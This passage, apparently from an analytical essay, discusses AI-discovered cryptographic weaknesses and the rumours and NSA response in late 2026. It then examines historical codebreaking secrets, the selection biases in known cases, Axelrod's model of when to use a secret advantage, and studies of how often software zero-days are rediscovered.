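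Anthropic said that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Structured lattices follow a repeating pattern, which allows shorter keys but may give an attacker something to exploit. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that he asked in 2022 why the new standards used them despite this risk, when longer keys would have avoided it, and that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

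### How the story came out

The lattice result and the undisclosed weaknesses became public within the same week, amid claims that an AI company had broken RSA.

- By 25 November people were saying online that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation from either company.
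- On 27 November Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had separately heard endless rumours of worse, about which he knew nothing specific.
- Over the following weekend an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that the review group had not yet published. Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that a company might have cracked RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, describes both episodes.
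- On the morning of 30 November Germany's information security agency said it was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, the common version of RSA with a 2,048-bit public number. Anthropic announced the lattice result later that day.
- On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the government's call to upgrade, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
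- On 3 December the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic lay behind the warning. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.
- On 5 December the two companies confirmed the findings in a joint statement.
- On 6 December Reuters reported that Google had also paused such research and that the NSA was considering new restrictions.

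### The claim that RSA had fallen

The rumoured algorithm would have factored numbers in polynomial time, meaning the work grows fairly slowly as the numbers get longer. If the work grew with the cube of the length, doubling the length of an RSA key would make the attack take only eight times as long. Longer keys would therefore offer little protection, whereas they would have restored HAWK's security.

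The original source of this claim is unknown. Aaronson wrote that he could not trace the rumours' "chain of custody", and Musk did not name a source. The German agency was checking a claim made by others, but the headline of Tangermann's article presented its inquiry as a warning that RSA might have been broken. The rumour looked better supported as prominent people repeated it, although none of them added evidence.

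Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, is harder to dismiss because he spoke after a briefing. On the evening of 2 December he called the findings a "big deal". *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that he suggested in a post, which he later deleted, that they were worse than a break of RSA-2048. He may have meant that the findings affected more systems than RSA, not that anyone could already read the traffic.

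Most other reports suggest that there was no practical break. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times's finding that nobody had broken RSA-2048. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would still be a serious finding, though it is unclear how much computing power would be enough.

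Some of the confusion came from other mathematics in the news. That week someone had proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Aaronson imagined a financial writer who thinks this has something to do with VPNs, the private networks that companies use. The proof was a step towards showing that some problems are truly hard, which secure cryptography requires. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes further rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to The Defiant, Google had also published papers on a weaker kind of speed-up than the rumours described. Someone hearing all this second-hand could easily have combined several real results into a false report.

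Investors reacted before they knew which claims were true. Cryptocurrencies, which use digital signatures to prove ownership, lost about $200 billion in value over 24 hours, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Sabin also reports that bitcoin had fallen more than 40 percent since 4 September. Much of that period came before the rumours, so they cannot explain the whole fall.

### What the companies have confirmed

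The joint statement of 5 December is the best source on the undisclosed findings because it comes from the companies that made them, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. They say their researchers separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

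The two companies also say that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, likewise said that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

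Neither the companies nor the two governments have named an affected algorithm. The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, because the recommended remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace those methods but not ciphers like AES. The NSA also listed several methods for operators to remove, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The list is only weak evidence that those methods have flaws, because the NSA had never approved them for national security systems.

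The NSA's guidance also contains evidence against a complete break of RSA, because the agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot upgrade yet. Moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would multiply an attacker's work by only 1.5³, or about 3.4, if that work grew with the cube of the key length. The advice makes much more sense if RSA is sound, or if the new weakness only reduces its security, as the July attack did to HAWK. The NSA could be concealing something worse, but then it would be recommending a nearly useless measure to operators of its own government's most sensitive networks.

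The NSA urged everyone to adopt post-quantum standards two days after Anthropic announced an attack on the lattice mathematics behind two of them. The advice still makes sense, because the attack needs a quantum computer and would be impractical even with one. A large quantum computer would break RSA, and the undisclosed weaknesses now give organisations another reason to replace the older methods.

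### What a rival could have learned

The discoveries needed no visible new facilities. Bletchley Park had to build huts and order bombes, whereas the researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing models their companies had developed anyway. If VandeHei's sources are right, turning the findings into a working attack could take a great deal of computing power, which a rival might notice. The companies could avoid leaving that trace because they did not use the findings.

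American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A foreign intelligence service could infer from this public change of schedule alone that the two companies took the findings seriously.

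Leaks revealed the secret's existence but not its technical content. VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer, so they kept it from the public for roughly three to six months. According to Faisal's account of the *New York Times* report, the NSA asked for a pause weeks before the rumours began. People who knew about the pause may have started some of the rumours, though nobody has shown this.

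The lattice result leaked more fully. Anthropic had briefed many outside cryptographers, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson. He posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. A hash is meant to be impossible to reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles and hashed them until one matched, much as a codebreaker tests a crib. The title alone was enough for specialists to work out roughly what Anthropic had found.

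The companies seem to have protected the more dangerous findings better by telling fewer people, but outside specialists are the best placed to check a result. Anthropic could publish the lattice attack with an independent judgement of its importance, while outsiders have to take the size of the undisclosed weaknesses largely on trust.

A rival could also find the weaknesses for itself. Germany and Japan used their own ciphers, so learning that one had been broken would mainly have helped them protect their messages. In 2026, Americans, Chinese and everyone else rely on many of the same public cryptographic methods, so announcing that a weakness exists warns defenders but also gives every capable attacker a reason to look for it.

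Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings within months of each other, whereas GCHQ's shortest lead over outside researchers was two years. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, the first to find it was ahead by months at most, even before any leak. If they found different weaknesses, the case shows only that similar models were becoming able to find them at about the same time, which would still make a long lead less likely.

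### The choice to warn, and the pause

The companies warned defenders early, whereas IBM had kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. Like IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their methods secret, but the public learned of the weaknesses within months, soon enough for organisations to start replacing the affected systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also had commercial reasons to warn people, since they depend on internet encryption and an attack using the weaknesses they found would have damaged their reputations. The NSA's interests were more mixed, because its job includes reading foreign communications. It still issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. Among other things, it feared that China might steal the companies' work.

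The warning cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. Moscow had the same problem with Venona, because the United States had already copied the Soviet messages it was decrypting.

The most recent dispute is over who may look for further weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic has held back such work since October and that Google effectively stopped in November. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and requiring that the agency see significant codebreaking results first. It is also considering limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules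 or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

Critics doubt that restrictions on American companies can stop a mathematical idea from spreading. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because the estimate concerns the models' general ability, and a Chinese company might be further behind, or ahead, in cryptanalysis.

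A pause reduces the number of new results that a spy could steal, but it does not stop a foreign company from finding the same weaknesses, and it slows the people who would find them for the defenders. Mythos used familiar tools against HAWK, which suggests that rediscovery is a serious possibility, so a long pause seems likely to do more harm than good unless American companies are leaking badly. Anthropic and OpenAI hint at the same concern in their statement. They note that American laboratories are not the only ones and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. According to Geo News, some non-American cryptographers also fear that the government could classify their findings and then bar them from seeing their own work.

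### Discoveries that nobody announces

The existence of the undisclosed weaknesses became known because two companies reported them and a government decided to issue a warning. A company or intelligence agency that found a similar weakness and kept it secret would not have needed to brief outsiders or hurry its own upgrade in public, so outsiders would have seen no sign of the discovery. The events of 2026 therefore cannot show how often such discoveries happen or how long they stay secret.

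They also cannot show whether someone else had already found these weaknesses. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence that the British and American agencies had not known of it. But an agency that had been secretly using the weakness for years would have had good reason to let others call it new, and a Chinese or Russian agency in the same position would have had no reason to comment.

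## What the known cases leave out

The public knows of the older codebreaking successes and the weaknesses found in 2026 only because somebody revealed them. These cases are not a random sample of all broken ciphers, so they are a poor guide to how often such secrets last.

The known cases of secret codebreaking are subject to two opposing selection biases. Long-kept secrets become famous while people forget the short-lived ones, which makes secrecy look more durable than it is. But secrets that are still being kept are missing from the record, which makes secrecy look less durable.

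### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose codebreakers make 100 breaks. Sixty of them stay secret for one year, thirty for five years and ten for thirty years. Their secrecy totals 510 years, so the true average is 5.1 years.

A codebreaking success that lasts longer affects more events, leaves more documents and involves more people who may write memoirs. Suppose, therefore, that the chance anyone remembers it is proportional to how long it lasted.

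| Years secret | Breaks | Total years | Share of remembered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 12% |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 29% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 59% |

Remembered cases lasted about 19 years on average, nearly four times the true average for all breaks. Most of them are thirty-year secrets, although only one break in ten lasted that long. It is crude to assume that a break's chance of being remembered is exactly proportional to how long it lasted, but a weaker link would still inflate the average. If the chance rose only with the square root of the length, the remembered average would be about 11 years.

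Now suppose all 100 breaks happened in the same year, and a historian counts them twenty years later. The ten that stay hidden longest are still secret, so she doesn't know about them. A complete list of the other ninety would give her an average of 2.3 years, and a list that favoured the longer secrets would give 3.9. Once the last ten have come out, a list that favours the longer secrets would give 19. The first two estimates are lower than the true average for all 100 breaks, and the third is far higher.

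In 1974, Winterbotham's book revealed that the West had broken Enigma, a secret that had lasted forty-one years. From the cases known in 1967, a historian could reasonably have concluded that such secrets usually come out in a decade or so. Those cases included Room 40, the Soviet telegrams that Britain read in the 1920s, the Japanese codes that Herbert Yardley's office read after the First World War, and Magic. The public had learned of each within about twelve years of the first break. Deutsch notes that Kahn's history of codebreaking, published in 1967, listed no Western successes against Enigma.

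### Breaks and failures without a history

Short-lived breaks are hard to find in the records. Yardley ran M.I.8, the US Army's codebreaking office in the First World War. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* quotes the office's claim to have read almost 11,000 messages in 579 different systems within eighteen months. Yardley probably wrote this himself to win funding, so he may have exaggerated. But even a tenth as many systems would be more than most histories of codebreaking could describe, and the total doesn't show how long M.I.8 could read each one.

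A victim that discovers its cipher has been broken has little reason to announce it. It changes the cipher, and the codebreakers lose access without necessarily learning why, as the Americans did with the Soviet ciphers in 1948. If neither side later opens its files, historians never learn of the case.

Lists of successes also leave out the ciphers that nobody broke, so a reader who knows only about Enigma and Purple may overestimate how often clever people with plenty of intercepts succeed. Around 1930 Josh Cooper, a British codebreaker, studied about 3,000 Soviet naval messages that a listening station in Palestine had collected. *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (McKay 1997) describes one cipher in which the Soviets disguised each message with a table of 30 to 40 numbers and never used that table again. Cooper calculated that he would need messages about 200 groups long, enough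 to run through the table at least five times. The average message had 30 groups and the longest had 100, so he saw very little chance of progress.

### Britain publishes Soviet telegrams

The Government Code and Cypher School started in 1919 with 53 staff, some of them from Room 40. According to McKay, it soon broke the fairly simple ciphers used by the new Soviet state's diplomats. One of its codebreakers, Fetterlein, had worked in the tsar's codebreaking office. British agents also obtained copies of Soviet telegrams from the post offices in Persia and Peking.

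On 12 May 1927 British police raided the London offices of ARCOS, a Soviet trading organisation. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons that the police had been investigating secret agents who were after confidential documents about the armed forces (Hansard, 1927). The police did not find the stolen War Office papers they wanted. The government published intercepted Soviet telegrams to justify the raid and its decision to break off relations with Moscow. Some of the decrypts from Peking were read aloud in the Commons.

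The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls Britain's publication of decrypted Soviet messages counter-productive, because the Soviets switched to a method Britain could not break. The NSA's paper on Room 40 reports that the Soviets immediately began using one-time pads for all their diplomatic messages. German codebreakers still recalled the episode with amazement in 1945.

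British officials had revealed their success before, but McKay writes that the codebreakers kept reading Soviet telegrams despite "spectacular leaks" and Soviet countermeasures. Moscow knew well before 1927 that its codes had been broken, but its earlier remedies were too weak. Even the one-time pads protected only some of its communications. From 1930, work by the British codebreaker John Tiltman made it possible to read messages from the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties.

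### Germany reacts to Room 40

Peaslee began filing his copies of Room 40's decrypts in the sabotage lawsuit on 14 March 1927. Two weeks later, the German army's cipher office called a hasty meeting with Enigma's manufacturer about adding a plugboard. The office signed a contract on 2 May that required total secrecy about the changes. The foreign ministry already used one-time pads and had bought a machine to print them for 5,000 Reichsmarks in 1925. It received three proposals for new equipment on 19 May 1927 and that October paid 17,800 Reichsmarks for the one it chose.

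Germany also hinted that the decrypts were forgeries, and Peaslee asked Hall whether the British could prove otherwise. Hall offered to have his old colleagues decipher the original telegrams again while Peaslee watched. The Germans then dropped the objection. NSA's paper suggests that this gave German cryptographers the proof they needed to convince their superiors that the British had solved the messages rather than stolen the texts.

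The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuit caused the changes, but the captured German documents never mention the decrypts, so their effects "must be inferred", according to NSA's paper. The manufacturer had applied for a patent on a variable plugging arrangement in August 1926, seven months before Peaslee's filing. The leak therefore didn't give Germany the idea of a plugboard, though it may well have led the army to order one sooner.

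The German navy showed no sign of alarm in 1927 and adopted the plugboard Enigma only in 1934, when the Poles were already reading the army's version. Germany had reacted quickly when an earlier codebreaking secret was exposed, but it ended up relying on Enigma, whose breaking became an even more famous secret.

### Yardley's book and Japan

After the First World War, Yardley ran a small codebreaking office in New York for the army and the State Department. He broke a Japanese diplomatic code in late 1919. During the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, his staff read a telegram telling Japan's delegates how far they could retreat. Japan was demanding seven tons of large warships for every ten American tons, but its delegates could accept six if pressed. The American negotiators kept pressing and got the lower figure.

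The State Department stopped funding Yardley's office in 1929. He was out of work as the Depression began, and in June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described the office's successes in detail. No law yet prohibited this, according to NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018).

The book caused a furor in Japan, where two large newspapers serialised it. In August the foreign ministry's communications department asked permission to buy 138 copies, to show embassies how vulnerable their codes were. The ministry soon began replacing its hand ciphers with a machine. In October the US Navy reported that a foreign navy, evidently Japan's, had completely changed its systems. The US Navy expected that reconstructing them would take all its codebreakers at least two years.

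The US Army first translated a message from Red, Purple's predecessor, in February 1937, according to NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline*. The book explains at most part of the gap of more than five years, because the army's codebreaking service was tiny and did not start on Red until 1936. It then solved the machine fairly quickly. Japan must also have been developing a cipher machine before the book appeared, since it could hardly have designed one in a few months. The book probably had more effect on when embassies received the machine than on whether they did.

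In *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, Nedved (2023) reports that Frank Rowlett thought Yardley's disclosures "helped us a lot more than it hurt us". Nedved, an NSA historian who set out to emphasise Yardley's contributions, argues that the disclosures pushed the United States to improve its own ciphers. They also alarmed Japan, but with less lasting results, since Japan apparently did not test its cipher after the German warning of 1941.

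### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo, sent Washington long reports on the British army's plans and problems in North Africa. In the autumn of 1941, Italian agents opened the military attaché's safe at the American embassy in Rome, photographed a codebook and put it back. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* (2022) reconstructs how Italy and Germany used the codebook to read Fellers's reports, and how they lost that ability.

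Wilhelm Flicke, a former German codebreaking official, dates the first readable messages to about December 1941. In *Supplement to the Report on the Decipherment of the Telegrams* (1949), he says that for months commanders could have a full translation within a few hours. In June 1942 one report described a coming British commando attack on Axis airfields. The Germans warned the airfields, and most of the attack failed.

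Bletchley Park was reading the Enigma messages in which the Germans passed on what they had learned. From 24 April, its decrypts mentioned a well-informed source on British plans. Margaret Storey, an analyst who looked for such leaks, at first suspected a German agent. Then a message decrypted on 10 June called British training "inferior according to American ideas", which pointed to an American.

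When the British warned Washington, Friedman replied that Cairo had stopped using the code and that enemy agents were probably to blame. German and Japanese officials had also blamed enemy agents when they heard such warnings. But the British could send the text of a German message that closely matched one of Fellers's reports. By 16 June Washington had confirmed the leak. The next day it wrote an order to change the code, but the telegraph company failed to send it, and Fellers went on using the old code for another week.

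German codebreakers guessed wrongly about why they had lost the source. In *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, Flicke blames a German radio play, broadcast on 27 June, in which an American attaché in Cairo sent reports to Washington. But the head of Italian military intelligence noticed that the messages became less useful from 25 June, before the broadcast. Flicke also guessed that someone at the Vatican had warned the Americans, and neither guess involved Enigma.

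In its notes to Flicke's article, the CIA warns that he exaggerates how much the messages mattered to Rommel, so the case is better evidence of how such secrets end. The Axis lost this secret because Britain still had one of its own, so the two secrets are not independent examples of how long secrecy lasts.

### How short the short cases were

These four cases are useful corrections to the story of Ultra, but only one of them was really brief.

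| Messages | From first break to exposure | From exposure to first known response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet diplomatic telegrams | up to 8 years | immediate | McKay; NSA |
| German messages read by Room 40 | 13 years, counting to the lawsuit | 2 weeks | NSA |
| Japanese diplomatic telegrams | about 11 years | about 2 months | NSA |
| Fellers's reports | about 6 months | 8 or 9 days after Washington confirmed the leak | New Lines Magazine; Flicke |

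Even a list put together to show how secrets fail consists mostly of secrets that lasted for years. A bias toward well-documented cases would produce this, since a break that lasted three weeks in 1925 probably has no book, lawsuit or parliamentary debate to preserve it. The response times are also biased, because they come only from cases in which the victim is known to have responded. They leave out cases like that of the German army, which found decrypts of its own messages in Poland in 1939 and still kept Enigma.

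The victims' own investigations exposed none of the four cases. A government, a retired admiral and a former head of a codebreaking office each revealed their own side's success. Fellers's case came to light because an ally was reading the enemy's messages. This pattern may partly reflect which cases historians can see, because a side that reveals its own codebreaking leaves published evidence, while a victim that quietly tested and replaced its cipher would leave much less.

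### What agencies choose to release

Intelligence agencies decide which of their old files outsiders may see, and they have reasons to prefer releasing successes. In a foreword to Benson's history of Venona, William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, recalled believing since the 1970s that someone had to write it "to show the magnificent work of NSA and its predecessors". He also wanted readers to learn from the story. An agency with these aims has less reason to publish a history of a cipher it failed to break.

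Agencies also release unflattering material. The same history covers the Soviet agent inside Arlington Hall, and the NSA has published accounts of the American losses of 1948. But a loss of that size shows how much the agency had been reading beforehand. An agency has no such reason to publicize a small operation that achieved little and ended after a few months.

Governments may also hide whose messages they read. Much of Room 40's work concerned neutral countries, but according to NSA's paper, the material that got out dealt only with German messages and German agents. A list of the office's successes published in 1960 would have shown only some of its targets. Governments can admit to reading an old enemy's telegrams much more easily than those of a country that is now a friend.

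Official histories can leave gaps even decades later. The British official history of wartime intelligence states that all work on Soviet ciphers stopped in 1941. McKay compares this with the recollection of Robert Cecil, a wartime assistant to the head of the British secret service, who described decrypting Moscow's instructions to communist resistance groups after 1943. Cecil may have misremembered, but if he was right, the official account left out an operation against an ally.

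### What the biases leave standing

Even with these omissions, the known cases show that codebreakers can read a major power's most important messages for years without that power realising it. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, and Enigma is such a case, however many short-lived breaks have been forgotten. Crypto AG's long list of customers provides a second example.

The known cases do not show that codebreaking successes typically stay secret for long. That claim would rest on an average of famous cases, and the invented example shows how far such an average can be from the truth. The claim that these secrets usually come out quickly has no better support, because the cases that would count most against it are still secret. Nobody can say which bias is larger without knowing how many of those cases there are.

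A better estimate would need a list of cases drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. An agency could take every foreign cipher it was attacking on a certain day in, say, 1950, including those it never broke, and record when the users of each broken cipher found out and when the agency lost access. Some agencies may have the records to do this, but no such list is public. Without one, counting the known codebreaking successes cannot give the probability that a secret advance will go unnoticed.

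## How long a secret advantage lasts and when to use it

Codebreakers have lost their secret advantages in many ways, sometimes long before the secret came out. The durations below start from the first success.

| Advantage and first success | Victim acts on it | Another rival knows | Public knows | What ended the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 40, 1914 | 5 years on suspicion, 13 on proof | Unclear | 11 years | Disclosure |
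| Enigma as a whole, 1933 | Not before its defeat in 1945 | About 10 years (Soviet Union) | 41 years | Germany's defeat |
| Atlantic U-boat Enigma, 1941 | Not before its defeat | Unclear | 33 years | A largely routine change, within a year (regained ten months later) |
| Purple, 1940 | Not before its defeat | Under 8 months (Germany) | 5 years | Japan's defeat |
| Allied convoy cipher, introduced in 1941 | About 2 years at most | Unclear | 36 years at most | Discovery |
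| Soviet ciphers read after the war, about 1945 | About 3 years | Unclear | 55 years at most | Probably a spy |
| Venona's KGB messages, 1946 | 3 years at most | Unclear | 49 years | The readable messages ran out |
| Crypto AG, 1970 | 22 years (Iran, which reportedly bought again) | Soviet Union and China suspicious throughout | 25 years for the rigging, 50 for the ownership | The company closed |
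| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | No known victim | About 16 years | About 16 years | Rediscovery |
| Weaknesses that AI models found, 2026 | Within months | Unclear | 3 to 6 months | Disclosure |

Britain kept its breaking of the U-boat cipher secret for decades, but its first period of reading the messages lasted less than a year. By contrast, American codebreakers continued to decrypt Soviet messages in the Venona project long after Moscow knew about it.

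Whoever holds a secret advantage can't know how long it will last. They have to decide whether to use it now and perhaps lose it, or save it for something more important.

### Axelrod's dice game

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) treated when to use a secret advantage as a general problem. He counted broken codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as resources for surprising a rival. Using any of them risks revealing it.

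He illustrated the choice with a die. His figures fit a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any roll and collect $3 for each spot showing. The fee is the cost of waiting for a good roll. A player who stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. A player who waits for a six collects $18 but needs six rolls on average, which cost $21, for an average loss of $3. The best rule is to stop at three or more, which wins $8.25 on average.

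### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this model to secret ways into a rival's computers. The owner knows what is at stake this year, but knows only the probabilities for later years. Three numbers describe its position:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it alone.
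- The discount, w, is what a gain next year is worth today. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents.

The owner picks a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. Call the chance of such stakes in any year q, and their average size G. In a year of use the owner gains G on average and has a chance S of keeping the resource. In a year of waiting it gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. The value of the resource, V, is therefore

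V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

and solving for V gives

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.95. If the threshold is 4, then q is ½ and G is 5. With S = 0.2, V is 2.5 / (1 − 0.855 + 0.3375), or about 5.2. The other thresholds give these values:

| Lowest stakes at which the owner acts | V if S = 0.9 | V if S = 0.2 |
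|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

An owner should use a stealthy resource every time, but should wait for a 4 or better if the resource will probably not survive use.

Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving from P to S, so the expected loss from using it is w(P − S)V. With S = 0.9, this loss is about 0.8, so the resource is worth using even for stakes of 1. With S = 0.2, the loss is about 3.5, so stakes of 3 are too small but 4 is enough.

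Stealth and persistence both make a resource more valuable. Stealth lowers the threshold for using it, because the resource is more likely to survive use, while persistence raises the threshold, because the resource is more likely to last if saved. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the resource has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year if unused, and the best policy is to use it at once, however low the stakes.

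Rare but enormous stakes also favour waiting. Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The owner with S = 0.2 should now wait for a stake of 16 or more, and even the owner with S = 0.9 should pass up the two smallest. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn that a government that sees few attacks in quiet years may wrongly conclude it is safe, when a rival is saving its best resource for a crisis.

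### Daily reading and visible attacks

For passive use, such as reading a decrypt, S is about equal to P and the expected loss is close to zero. A codebreaking service should therefore read everything it can, as Bletchley Park tried to do.

Shooting down Yamamoto was a high-stakes use of JN-25 decrypts with low stealth (S), the chance that a source survives being used. On this model, it made sense only if killing him was worth more than the intelligence the US could expect to lose from JN-25. The US could still read the code afterward, but this does not prove that the risk was small, since a source with S = 0.2 survives one use in five.

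Cover stories raised S. If a reconnaissance flight raises S from 0.2 to 0.9, the value of the resource in the example rises from 5.2 to 18.4, and the owner can act on it every year instead of every other year. The flights and false reports that the Allies used to protect Ultra seem like a small effort compared with that gain.

The formula assumes that an owner gains nothing while it waits, so it understates the case for caution with a broken cipher. Codebreakers gain from reading messages while they wait. Suppose reading the enemy's messages is worth 1 a year for as long as the break lasts. With S = 0.2, the best threshold for a visible attack rises from 4 to 6. If reading is worth 2 a year, the owner should never attack. This supports the Allied rule against risking the source for a momentary tactical advantage, at least where the cover was thin. With good cover the rule is harder to defend,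 as some American officers argued.

Axelrod also noted that the owner of a secret has more reason in a long peace than in war to use it on smaller things, such as influencing what weapons a rival buys. If the secret has a fixed chance of being lost each year, and important events are years apart, it may well be gone before the next one.

### How well the model fits real attacks

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It went undetected for 17 months, partly because it damaged the machines in short bursts and hid the speed changes from the control panel. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet had good stealth and low persistence, so its makers were right to use it soon.

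The claim of low persistence is doubtful. It is based on Stuxnet's dependence on four separate secret flaws, but the same source reports that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If each of Stuxnet's flaws had an independent 95 percent chance of lasting three years, there was an 81 percent chance that all four would last.

Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of these minerals, which are used in electronics and cars, and cut them off after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for a more serious dispute.

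These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated S and P after they knew what had happened, and in most cases they could have found values that made the decision look sensible.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Secret software flaws provide measurements of P, which codebreaking does not. A zero-day is a flaw with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Intelligence agencies and criminals keep stocks of both.

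The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of researchers called BUSBY in the report. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the software flaws they used became public. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. Some exploits stopped working in new versions of the software because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, much as a new codebook could shut out codebreakers whom nobody suspected.

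In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock of flaws. This would make P about 0.94, close to the figure in the worked example. But the yearly rate varied widely, and if flaws were lost at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 percent a year.

A few months later a Harvard study put the risk much higher. It found that a second party discovered 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, lowered this estimate in October after finding mistakes in their data. Some of the supposed rediscoveries in the Chrome browser were duplicates generated by Google's own testing software, and others were repeat reports from one person. The corrected rate was 12.7 percent across 2,679 flaws,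 ranging from 3.5 percent for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for the Android phone system.

Herr and colleagues also removed a thought experiment about American intelligence agencies. In the July version, they had estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the government was hiding and other people had rediscovered.

The RAND study by Ablon and Bogart measured how many of one group's secret flaws became public, while the Harvard study by Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report flaws to a software maker report the same one. Those people may search in similar places and find the easier flaws, which would raise the Harvard rate. But they have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, which lowers it. The Harvard records also miss some rediscoveries. In 2014, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious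 flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL credited only one team, so even this famous rediscovery is missing from the 3.5 percent.

Neither study measures how likely a rival agency is to find the same flaw and also keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this is the worry, and it is what a government most wants to know. The NSA exploits leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers offer a small clue. Herr and colleagues report that someone else already knew of one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against generalising from so few.

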